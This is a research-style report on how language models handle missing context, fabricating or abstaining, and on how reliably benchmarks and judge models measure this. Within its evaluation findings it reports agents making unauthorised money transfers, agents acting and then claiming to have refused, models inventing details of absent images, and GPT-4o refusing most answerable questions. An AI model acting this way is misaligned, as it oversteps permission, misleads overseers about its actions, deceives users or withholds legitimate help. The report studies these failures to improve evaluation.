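# Reproducibility of language model behaviour when context is missing, across runs and vendors

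## What a model can do when information is missing

Many requests to a large language model depend on information it does not have, for instance because the user forgot to attach a file or left out a detail. The model may then invent the missing information, state that it is missing, ask for it, or stop. People who build software on these models need to know which of these will happen, and whether it will happen again on the next attempt or with another company's model.

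Missing context is information that a task needs but nobody has given the model. Fabrication means inventing a substitute for that information and presenting it as if it were known. Researchers also call this confabulation, and often treat it as a kind of hallucination.

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They told the model to give a day and month only if it knew the date. In three separate attempts, it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. Although the dates differed, the model behaved the same way each time, answering when it should have declined.

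### Kinds of missing context

Four kinds come up repeatedly in tests and in practice:

- An absent file or image. A patient asks about a photograph of a skin mark, but the upload failed. Models often miss such a failure and describe a picture anyway, as Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found.
- A fact absent from a supplied document. A user pastes in a contract and asks for the notice period, and the contract does not mention one.
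- An unstated parameter, meaning a value that a piece of software needs before it can run. The developer guide Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* has the example of a user who asks "What's the weather?" when the weather tool requires a place.
- An absent tool. An assistant with access to a bank account has to verify a payment before sending it, and the verification tool is not there.

The birthday does not strictly belong in any of these, because the request was complete and the model had not learned the fact. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, distinguishes problems with the query (it is ambiguous, incomplete or lacks context), limits of the model's knowledge, and conflicts with human values, which include harmful requests. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates the three with questions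 about the release date of the film *Casino Royale* (more than one film has that title), the author of a novel that does not exist, and how to pick the lock on a front door.

When a model abstains because information is missing, the user can supply it, for example by naming the year of the film or uploading the photograph again. Declining a harmful request is a separate behaviour, called a safety refusal, and more detail will not make such a request acceptable.

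The separation is less clean inside the network. Itai and colleagues built pairs of requests that differ only in the troublesome phrase and, for each type of request, averaged the difference in the network's internal activity over 64 pairs. Adding this difference while the model generated a reply made it abstain more often, and subtracting it made it abstain less often. A difference computed from one type of request also shifted abstention on the others. The experiments cover only two small models, of about three and four billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to large ones. If it does, extra safety training could change how often a model declines incomplete requests without making it better at detecting that something is missing.

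### The range of responses

The weather question shows the main options. A model can call the tool with "New York" as the location, the example guess in Anthropic's guide. It can say that it has no location, or ask for one. It can end its turn without doing or explaining anything. Or it can point out that the user named no city and use New York anyway.

This report counts both stating the gap and asking about it as abstention, since in both cases the model withholds an answer it has no basis for. Stopping silently is harder to classify. It does no direct damage, but the user does not learn what went wrong. Mentioning the gap and carrying on is even harder to classify. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for replies that combine a refusal with an answer, such as when the model says it cannot answer and then guesses. An openly stated assumption about the weather is harmless,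 and many users would prefer it to a question.

Going ahead despite missing information does more harm when a model can take actions. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models as agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, in simulated environments. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, acknowledged that a verification tool was missing and then made unauthorised transfers of $500. Other tasks called for abstention because of a contradiction or a high-stakes action. Across all the tasks that called for abstention, the agents abstained properly in 59.9% of runs, went ahead without objecting in 19.7%, held back from the action without communicating a refusal in 17.8%, and acted but then claimed to have refused in 2.6%.

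A model makes a false commitment when it answers or acts without the information it needs, and a false abstention when it declines or asks a question even though the information was available. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A model that always declines never fabricates but is useless, so a low fabrication rate means little without the false abstention rate.

Some definitions of fabrication include instability. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, with results that are arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated attempts. The three birthdays fit this description. But a model that fills in New York every time is also fabricating, and repeating the prompt would not reveal it.

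### Why models answer anyway

Part of the explanation is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern the model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

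Later training could in principle teach the model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because of how developers test their models. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday, which is right one time in 365, scores higher on average than abstaining. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine grade this way, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for abstaining.

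OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

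The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. For *t* = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of three and nine points all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

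The same experiment tested a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. According to the scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% when the question did not mention scoring, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But it also cut the share of wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, as calculated from the scores with and without a one-point penalty.

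The experiment shows which behaviour the scoring favours, but does not measure how much of a model's guessing comes from developers chasing such scores. It also covers only factual questions. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of error excludes requests whose meaning depends on something outside the prompt, such as a question about phones from a user who means landlines. It seems likely that the incentive extends to missing files and parameters, since a test that rewards only finished tasks gives no credit for asking the user a sensible question, but this is an inference.

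### Sampling, temperature and the software around a model

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then picks one at random, with more likely tokens picked more often, in a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one.

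If a reply can begin only with a made-up date (probability 60%) or with "I don't know" (40%), the model fabricates in 60% of attempts at temperature 1, 69% at 0.5, and 100% at 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. In this example, lowering the temperature makes the replies more consistent but also makes fabrication more frequent.

Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) recounts a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The first difference appeared around token 103. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects how it rounds them. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly equally likely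 tokens the model picks, and all the text after that token may then differ. When the company used software that keeps the order fixed regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Users of many recent models cannot set the temperature to 0. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* states that Claude 4.7 and later models accept only the default temperature, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not offer the setting.

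A model's behaviour can also vary with who runs it and what software they use. The vendor is the company that develops a model, and the host is the company whose servers run it. DeepSeek is both when someone uses its app. But Kalai and colleagues used Meta's Llama 4 Scout through the website Hugging Face, and AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* describes how to use Anthropic's models on Amazon's Bedrock service.

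The harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. In the weather example, the model only writes a structured request that names the tool and the place. The harness runs the lookup and returns the result, which the model uses to write its reply. A harness can reject a request with a blank place, but it can't easily detect that "New York" was a guess.

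Vendors also publish harnesses, which complicates comparisons. Liu and colleagues ran OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, each in its own vendor's harness, so some of the difference they found between vendors may come from the harnesses.

### Five meanings of "reproducible"

A claim that a model's behaviour is reproducible may refer to the exact text, the decision on one item (a question or task in a test), the average rate over many items, the ranking of several models, or a pattern shared by one vendor's models.

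Identical text is the strictest standard of reproducibility and often the least relevant. For someone who wants to know whether a model will fabricate, the relevant standard is whether it makes the same decision each time about whether to answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates but chose to answer each time. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) found a similar gap on ordinary test questions, where the wording at temperature 0 varied between runs far more than the answer did.

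A model's average rate can stay steady while its decisions on individual items change. Suppose a model fabricates on 50 of 100 items, and again on 50 of 100 in a repeat test. These may be the same 50 items or the other 50. The average is 50% either way, but the flip rate, the share of items whose outcome changes between runs, is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. Real results fall in between. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three separate runs. Its success rate stayed close to 96%, but only 33 of the requirements had the same number of valid test cases in all three runs. The task did not involve missing context, but the same arithmetic applies to abstention.

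A ranking of models can stay the same when their average scores change, for example if a new instruction makes every model more cautious by a similar amount, but if two models are close, even a tiny change can alter their order. Liu and colleagues gave each model pairs of tasks, one it should complete and one it should decline, and counted the pairs it got entirely right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, a difference too small to support any ranking. Gemini correctly handled 90.5% of the tasks it should complete and 65.4% of those it should decline, against 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus, so which model comes first depends on which error matters more to the user. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results cannot show whether its decisions on individual tasks would hold across repeated runs.

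Showing a vendor-wide pattern takes still more evidence, because the pattern has to hold across different models. Anthropic's documentation gives reason to doubt that it would, since it describes Opus models as much more likely to ask about a missing parameter, whereas Sonnet may guess. Anthropic's *Define tools* contains a similar warning about Haiku. The two OpenAI models in the SimpleQA comparison differ even more, abstaining on 1% and 52% of the same questions.

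## How tests remove information and measure the response

Researchers who study missing context need tasks they know are incomplete. Most start with a complete task and remove something, so that they know exactly what the model lacks. Their methods differ in how sure they can be that the model needed the missing part, and in whether they also test the model on the complete task.

### Removing an image

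The simplest way to remove context is to ask about an image without sending one. Asadi and colleagues did this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates, bird species and satellite views. They sent only the text of each question, with no instructions and no hint that the image was missing. If a question could make sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

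The researchers then measured the mirage rate, the share of replies that neither mention the missing image nor express any uncertainty. The tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such replies more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, as is common in such tests, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

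Since there is no image, the model invents every visual detail in its reply. When given the same question about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Phantom-0 has no matching questions with images, so it doesn't measure how often a model declines when the image is there. A model that always replied that it could not see an image would get a perfect mirage rate of 0%.

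The mirage rate doesn't count refusals to answer questions about valid images, which is a practical problem for anyone who trains models to decline. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training based on ten different models cut the mirage rate on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the trained models also declined some questions about valid images.

After the training, blank images no longer produced any mirages. The remaining errors came from wrong images of the right general kind, as when a user attaches the wrong file. Phantom-0 does not cover this case. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) covers wrong files by testing three versions of the input: a related image, an unrelated image, and a blank or noisy one. It counts mirages only on the last two, since users want a confident answer about a related image.

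Removing an image also creates no real gap if the text gives the answer away, as it often does. Asadi and colleagues removed the images and videos from six established tests and found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without seeing an X-ray. If a test grades only the final answer, many fabrications will therefore count as successes.

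One remedy is to drop every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. For MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, this left 240. The filter is crude because some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses. With five options per question, three models guessing blindly and independently would eliminate about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). Phantom-0 avoids this problem by using open-ended questions and ignoring whether the answer is plausible.

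### Asking about things the documents do not contain

Confirming that a fact is absent is harder with text. A researcher who asks a model for the notice period in a real contract has to read the whole contract to check that it does not give one. The model may also have seen the contract during training.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoids both difficulties with a method called RIKER, which starts with the facts and generates the documents from them. A program takes invented entities and their details from a database and inserts them into templates, so no language model writes any of the text. Most of the questions have answers in the documents. The exceptions are questions about an entity that appears nowhere in the collection and questions about a detail that a particular document omits, such as the notice period. Because the correct response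 to every question is known in advance, software can score the responses without a second model as judge.

Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model fabricated answers to 1.19% of the unanswerable questions, while other strong models did so for 5–7%. Every model tested with 200,000 tokens exceeded 10%. A fabrication rate measured on short documents may therefore be far too low for long ones.

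RIKER also scores fabrication separately from the ability to find facts, and models with similar overall accuracy can differ widely in how often they fabricate. On the same type of NVIDIA hardware, at 32,000 tokens and temperature 0, GLM 4.5 Air had an overall accuracy of 92.2% and Qwen3 235B had 89.3%. GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 5.7% of the unanswerable questions, and Qwen3 235B to 22.8%.

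The method has two main weaknesses. Documents made from templates are more regular than real ones, which could make an omission easier to notice. RIKER's answerable questions are also not matched to its unanswerable ones. On the answerable questions, the accuracy score counts both wrong answers and declining to answer as failures, so the false abstention rate is unknown.

### Degrading a passage step by step

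In Phantom-0 and RIKER, the information is either present or absent. Real documents are often in between, for example when two passages disagree or a sentence has two readings. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests such cases by taking a question and a passage that answers it, then damaging either the question or the passage to varying degrees.

The researchers used six kinds of defect: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion that facts can't settle. For example, a passage might omit the name of a company's chief executive, or give two people's salaries when the question is about the average income in a city. Each defect comes in three intensities. At low intensity a competent reader could still work out the answer, so the model should answer. At medium and high intensity the model should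 refuse. They wrote 176 instructions for introducing these defects, about ten for each combination of kind and intensity.

The low-intensity items make this a demanding test of false abstention, because a model that answers easily from a clean passage may still decline to answer when the passage looks slightly odd.

Muhamed and colleagues began the simpler of their two tests with 100 questions that all the frontier models under evaluation had answered correctly from the undamaged passages, to make sure that failures came from the defects. Several language models then proposed altered versions and checked one another's proposals. Models approved 91% of their own proposals on average but only 82% of those from other models, so the researchers kept an item only if every model approved it. A human expert reviewed 180 of the resulting 1,600 items and accepted 93.1%, which suggests that around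 110 of the 1,600 are flawed.

The prompt gave the models a separate refusal code for each kind of defect. A refusal counted as correct only if it used the right code, although many users care mainly about whether the model declines. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on the single-passage test, with 73.0% correct refusals, but fell to 36.1% on a second test that used several documents per question.

The codes also make it clear to the model that it can refuse, which an ordinary request does not do. The results therefore show how well models recognise a defect when invited to look for one, and they may do worse without the invitation. The single-passage test can also count true answers as failures. Its questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real web searches, and a model may remember a well-known fact from training even after it has been deleted from the passage. Failing that answer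 is right for someone who needs answers based only on the supplied document, but the model has not fabricated anything.

### Changing one element of an agent's task

Agents need a different kind of test, because something may be missing from their tools or data, and the gap may appear only after they have started work. AgentAbstain, by Liu and colleagues, has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is complete and the other differs in a single element of the request, the data or the tools, so any difference between a model's responses to the two should come from that change.

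For example, one request is to find the boarding pass email for booking STN-48291 and save the attached ticket. The incomplete version leaves out the booking code, and the inbox contains several boarding pass emails, so the model could only guess which ticket to save. Requests in the two versions have almost the same average length (308 and 310 characters), so a model can't detect the incomplete ones by length.

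There are eight kinds of trigger, meaning reasons to abstain:

| Trigger | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | 39 | Send "the patient's record", with no patient named |
| Ambiguous action | 30 | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive or delete |
| Conflicting constraints | 32 | Find a nonstop flight with at least one stop |
| High-stakes action | 31 | Post the user's salary details to a company channel |
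| Insufficient tools | 34 | Send a Slack message with only email tools |
| Tool failure | 34 | The only search tool returns an error every time |
| Conflicting evidence | 30 | The user says 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm |
| Emergent risk | 33 | Files in a folder to clean up have a "do not delete" tag |

An agent can spot the first five from the request and the list of tools. It can discover the last three, which make up 97 of the pairs, only by using the tools.

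Only some of these triggers involve missing context in the sense used here. A missing parameter, an absent tool and a broken tool clearly do, and they account for 107 pairs. A request to publish one's own salary lacks nothing except perhaps a confirmation. The overall score therefore mixes several abilities and can differ considerably from the score for a single trigger. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tie overall, but on the missing-parameter pairs Gemini got 69.4% entirely right and Opus 55.3%. There are only 39 such pairs, so the difference is five or six pairs, which is weak evidence that Gemini is better at noticing missing parameters.

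The tasks run in 42 simulated environments, such as a retail order system or a file store, with 541 tools in total. Each tool always returns the same output for the same input and state, so if an agent behaves differently in a second run, the environment is not the cause. The simulation also logs the agent's actions. For the 131 pairs that involve changing something, such as sending an email, a program checks the log and a judge reads the agent's final message. An agent that sends the email and then claims to have declined fails. The other 132 pairs involve only a report, so the score depends on the judge alone.

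Language models generated the tasks and the environments. Human reviewers examined 140 of the pairs, and most reviewers considered 136 of them well designed. The simulations are simpler than real workplaces because nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and nobody answers the agent's questions. An agent that asks for the booking code passes, so the test does not measure whether it would have found the right ticket once it had the code.

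### Scoring both kinds of error

An abstention rate on its own misleads, as GPT-4o's results in *RefusalBench* show. On the single-passage test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Most of its apparent reliability therefore came from refusing in general.

A fair score must include both the false commitment rate, measured on the incomplete tasks, and the false abstention rate, measured on the complete ones.

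Both rates differ from the share of tasks a model fails. In AgentAbstain, an agent that silently stops work on an incomplete task fails it but has not made a false commitment. On the complete tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 failed about 24% but abstained on 18.8%. In most of the remaining failures, it apparently tried to do the task but did not finish a required action. The 18.8% is the relevant figure for a user who wants fewer unnecessary questions, because making the model more decisive would not necessarily fix the other failures.

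Liu and colleagues use paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model handles both the complete and the incomplete version of a task correctly. A model that always acts succeeds on every complete task and fails every incomplete one, and a model that always abstains does the reverse, so both score 0%. Averaging the two success rates is not a good measure because it would give both models 50%.

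Random behaviour also scores poorly. A model that ignores the content of the task and acts with probability *p* handles the complete version correctly with probability *p* and the incomplete version correctly with probability 1 − *p*. If the two choices are independent, it gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%, at *p* = 0.5. A model that acts three times out of four would score about 19%.

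Paired accuracy can also show whether the two skills are related. If success on one version were independent of success on the other, paired accuracy would equal the product of the two success rates. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that product is 59.2% and the actual paired accuracy is 59.5%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures are 60.4% and 59.4%. Across all 17 models, Liu and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.10 between success on the two versions of a pair. So an agent that reliably completes a certain kind of task is no more likely than another to notice when that task is missing something.

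Paired accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad and does not show which one a model makes. A low score may come from a model that rarely detects a gap, or from one that detects gaps fairly well but needs a lot of evidence before it stops.

### Separating discrimination from caution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two explanations. It assumes that each task gives the model some amount of evidence that information is missing, and that the model abstains whenever this evidence exceeds a threshold. Incomplete tasks give more evidence on average, but the amount varies, so some complete tasks give more evidence than some incomplete ones.

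The theory usually represents the evidence with two bell curves of equal width, one for incomplete tasks and one for complete tasks. The discrimination, *d*′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. A model with a high *d*′ is good at telling the two kinds of task apart. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A model leans towards acting if *c* is positive and towards abstaining if it is negative.

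Let H be the abstention rate on items that should draw abstention, and F the abstention rate on items that should not. F is the false abstention rate. If the centres of the curves are at *d*′/2 and −*d*′/2, then H is the part of the upper curve that lies above *c*, and F is the part of the lower curve that lies above *c*. This gives

z(H) = *d*′/2 − *c* and z(F) = −*d*′/2 − *c*,

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the discrimination, and adding them gives the criterion:

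*d*′ = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

If H and F are equal, the model abstains equally often whether or not anything is missing, and *d*′ is 0. With a neutral criterion, a *d*′ of 1 corresponds to an H of 69% and an F of 31%, and a *d*′ of 2 corresponds to an H of 84% and an F of 16%.

Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on about 80% of the AgentAbstain tasks that required it and on 18.8% of those that did not. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(18.8%) is −0.89, *d*′ is 0.84 + 0.89 = 1.73, and *c* is −½(0.84 − 0.89), or about 0.02. Liu and colleagues report 1.73 and 0.01, and the difference in *c* comes from rounding. Because *c* is close to zero, Opus has almost no bias toward or away from abstaining.

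Liu and colleagues published *d*′ and *c* for all five models in the table, and most of the percentages can be calculated from those values. Gemini 3 Flash has a *d*′ of 1.49 and a *c* of 0.85. Its false abstention rate is only 5.4%, but it abstained on fewer than half of the tasks that called for it.

| Model | *d*′ | *c* | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 | 68% | 6% |
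| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 80% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 | 46% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.54 | 48% | 15% |

A test made up entirely of incomplete tasks, like Phantom-0, would measure only H. It would put Opus well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best discrimination of the 17 models. It would also give Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o about the same score, although GPT-4o abstains unnecessarily almost three times as often.

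The formulas also show how a model's rates would change if only its threshold changed. If Gemini 3 Flash kept its *d*′ of 1.49 but had a neutral criterion, its H would rise from 46% to about 77%, close to the 80% for Opus, and its F would rise from 5% to about 23%. Most of the difference in H between Flash and Opus therefore comes from how readily they abstain rather than how well they detect a gap. A developer may be able to shift the threshold with a line in the prompt, but better detection probably requires a better model.

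A model's criterion may not carry over from one test to another. For GPT-4o in *RefusalBench*, an H of 95.7% and an F of at least 60% give a *c* of about −1 or lower, a strong lean towards refusing. In AgentAbstain its *c* is 0.54, a lean towards acting. The cause of the reversal is hard to identify because the tasks and prompts differ in many ways, but the refusal codes in the first test are an obvious candidate. Neither test alone justifies calling GPT-4o a cautious or an incautious model.

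Both measures assume that the two curves have equal widths, which cannot be confirmed from a single H and a single F, so the calculation for Gemini 3 Flash is an estimate. If a model abstains on all or none of the items of one kind, z is infinite and the formulas need a correction. Sampling error is also considerable. The 95% confidence interval for the *d*′ of Opus runs from 1.51 to 1.98, which includes the value for GPT-5.5.

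Like any average rate, *d*′ and *c* do not measure whether a model would treat a particular request the same way in a second run.

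## How a response is classified as fabrication or abstention

To calculate these rates, researchers must first decide whether each reply counts as an abstention. "I don't know" is easy to classify, but many replies express doubt in one sentence and give firm advice in the next. Researchers often use a judge model to classify the replies, and if it counts one model's replies as abstentions too readily, that model looks more careful than it is.

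### One set of medical replies, four judges

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. The test used 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, with about half of the user's final message deleted. Four models replied: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is smaller and cheaper than the other three. A reply passed if it acknowledged that important information was missing, expressed appropriate uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. It failed if it gave a confident answer as though the message were complete.

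GPT-5.5, the first judge, failed 6% of Opus's replies, 14% of its own, 16% of Grok's and 28% of Gemini's, which put GPT-5.5 in second place. Afrasyab then had all four models judge the same saved replies. The table gives the share of replies that each judge failed, and the last column averages the three judges from other vendors.

| Model that replied | GPT-5.5 as judge | Opus as judge | Grok as judge | Gemini as judge | Other vendors' judges |
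|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 22% | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 26% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 28% | 44% | 28% | 33% |

Opus ranks first under every judge. GPT-5.5 is alone in second place only when it is the judge. It ties with Grok for second when Opus judges, and ranks third when Grok judges and last when Gemini judges. Fifty prompts are too few to separate the middle models reliably, but all the judges classified the same replies, so their disagreement does not come from differences in the models' behaviour.

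GPT-5.5 rated its own replies 16 points higher than the other judges did. Part of this gap is leniency, since GPT-5.5 passed 84% of all replies and Grok passed only 72%. After an adjustment for GPT-5.5's leniency towards the other models, 11 points remained, which could still be chance. Across all four models, Afrasyab found that judges tended to favour their own vendor's replies (p = 0.04). Each vendor had only one model in the test, so the cause may be familiarity with a style of writing.

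The panel as a whole is steadier than any single judge. Whichever judge Afrasyab left out, the order was Opus, Grok, GPT-5.5, Gemini.

Using human raters changed the level of the rates more than switching between judges did. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, a physician, labelled 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One clinician passed 52%, the other 70%, and the majority vote of the three raters passed 54%. The judges passed between 66% and 84% of the same replies. The majority vote therefore classed 46% of the replies as overconfident, compared with 16% for GPT-5.5. Each model wrote only 12 or 13 of these replies, too few to rank the models by human judgement.

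Adding judges did not resolve the disagreement with the clinicians. All four judges passed 31 of the 50 labelled replies, but the stricter clinician failed 8 of those. The clinicians also disagreed with each other on 13 of the 50. Afrasyab suggests that both may have had a defensible policy, one wanting the model to ask before advising and the other accepting conditional advice. A better judge would not settle which policy to use, so whoever designs the test has to choose one and state it.

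Some of the prompts were also faulty. Of the 33 prompts behind the labelled replies, 14 were still answerable after the cut, and 7 asked for rewriting or administrative work, where expressing uncertainty is not much use. The judges disagreed most on prompts like these. Faulty prompts do not explain the judges' leniency, though, because the difference between the judges and the human majority grew from 21 points to 29 on the clinical prompts that really were missing information.

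### How far judges agree elsewhere

In AgentAbstain the choice of judge mattered much less. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge, then re-scored three of the tested models with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight GLM-5. The new judges agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92–97% of the responses. GPT-5.4 did not appear to favour its own vendor's model. GPT-5.5 had a paired accuracy of 52.6% under GPT-5.4, 51.2% under Haiku and 55.2% under GLM-5. GPT-5.4 also matched the majority of human annotators on 97.1% of 277 responses.

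The judges' instructions are a likely reason for the difference. The AgentAbstain judge gets a description of what counts as abstention for each of the eight triggers, whereas Afrasyab's judges got one sentence. But the AgentAbstain prompt also includes whether the agent was supposed to abstain, which may push different judges towards the same verdict.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also reports high agreement on abstention. Average pairwise agreement among its three judges was 92.3%, though two of them were versions of Llama 4.

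Deciding whether a reply contains a hallucination seems harder. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had five LLM judges check 200 replies from each of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, acting as a dental hygiene coach. All five flagged Qwen3-8B more often. The gap was 17.5 points with GPT-6.1 Sol as judge and between 1 and 3.5 points with the other four, too small to distinguish from zero. Without expert labels, nobody can tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol caught real errors that the others missed or flagged too much.

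Judges can also agree on how methods rank but disagree on individual replies. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares methods for predicting hallucinations and replaces the judge to see whether the results hold. The ranking of the methods barely changed, but on long answers from Mistral 7B, the two judges gave the same label only 72% of the time. If a judge labels two similar replies differently, the flip rate counts a change of decision that the model did not make.

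### Scoring without a judge

RIKER generates documents from known facts and needs no judge to classify replies. According to *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), the only correct reply to a question about something absent is "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent, and every other reply counts as fabrication. The same replies therefore always get the same score.

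A fabrication rate can be repeatable and still mislead. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, fabricated on 45.5% of these questions, and the far larger Llama-3.3-70B fabricated on 53.4%. But the small model answered only 9.1% of all questions correctly, compared with 60.9% for the large one, so its lower fabrication rate is not evidence that it is better at judging what the documents contain.

AgentAbstain checks an agent's action log for the names of forbidden tools, so it catches even attempts that leave no trace in the result. In one task that Liu and colleagues describe, three models tried to send $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low, so checking the balance afterwards would not have revealed the attempts.

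The check cannot distinguish an agent that deliberately refused from one that gave up. It also does not affect the score for tasks that only ask for a report. In 17 runs of such tasks, an agent took an action it should have avoided, said it had abstained, and passed.

A third alternative is to give the model a fixed list of options, one of which is to abstain. Afrasyab took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, deleted the correct option and added "None of the other answers is correct." Gemini wrongly chose another option on 6% of the questions, Grok on 11%, GPT-5.5 on 12% and Opus on 18%. This order is the reverse of the one in the conversation test under the GPT-5.5 judge, and a larger run with 300 questions reproduced it. Rejecting a list of wrong answers is a different task from noticing a shortened message, so scoring is not the only possible cause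 of the reversal. Still, whether Opus or Gemini looks better depends on which test is used.

Offering an abstention option can cause a model to abstain. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, trained small models on examples that included refusals. Some of the models then chose an abstention option on up to 95% of science questions for which abstaining was never correct. Without the option, these models answered as accurately as before the training.

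### Reading the answer out of the reply

A fixed list also requires software to find the chosen letter, and models do not always reply with only a letter. A common fallback rule takes the first A, B or C anywhere in the text, so a reply that begins "According to the passage" counts as A. In the worst configurations Rath examined, this rule could have affected up to 91% of the extracted answers, and it would have read almost all of those as A. Rath replaced the rule and excluded nine trained models whose replies contained no usable answer.

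There was also a fault in the answer key, which missed two phrasings of the "unknown" option and therefore had corrupted entries for 2,424 of 12,148 questions. Correcting these entries changed the main scores by at most 1.5 points, but for several models it reversed the sign of the difference between their abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions.

Extraction errors can be just as large on ordinary questions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three extraction rules, applied to the same 1,319 saved replies from Qwen3-8B to school maths problems, gave accuracies of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%.

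The errors also affect some models more than others. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a fixed search pattern found no answer in 98.7% of the smallest EuroLLM model's replies to a set of easy science questions, but found one in every reply from the next larger EuroLLM model. In a table of scores, this gap would look like a difference in ability.

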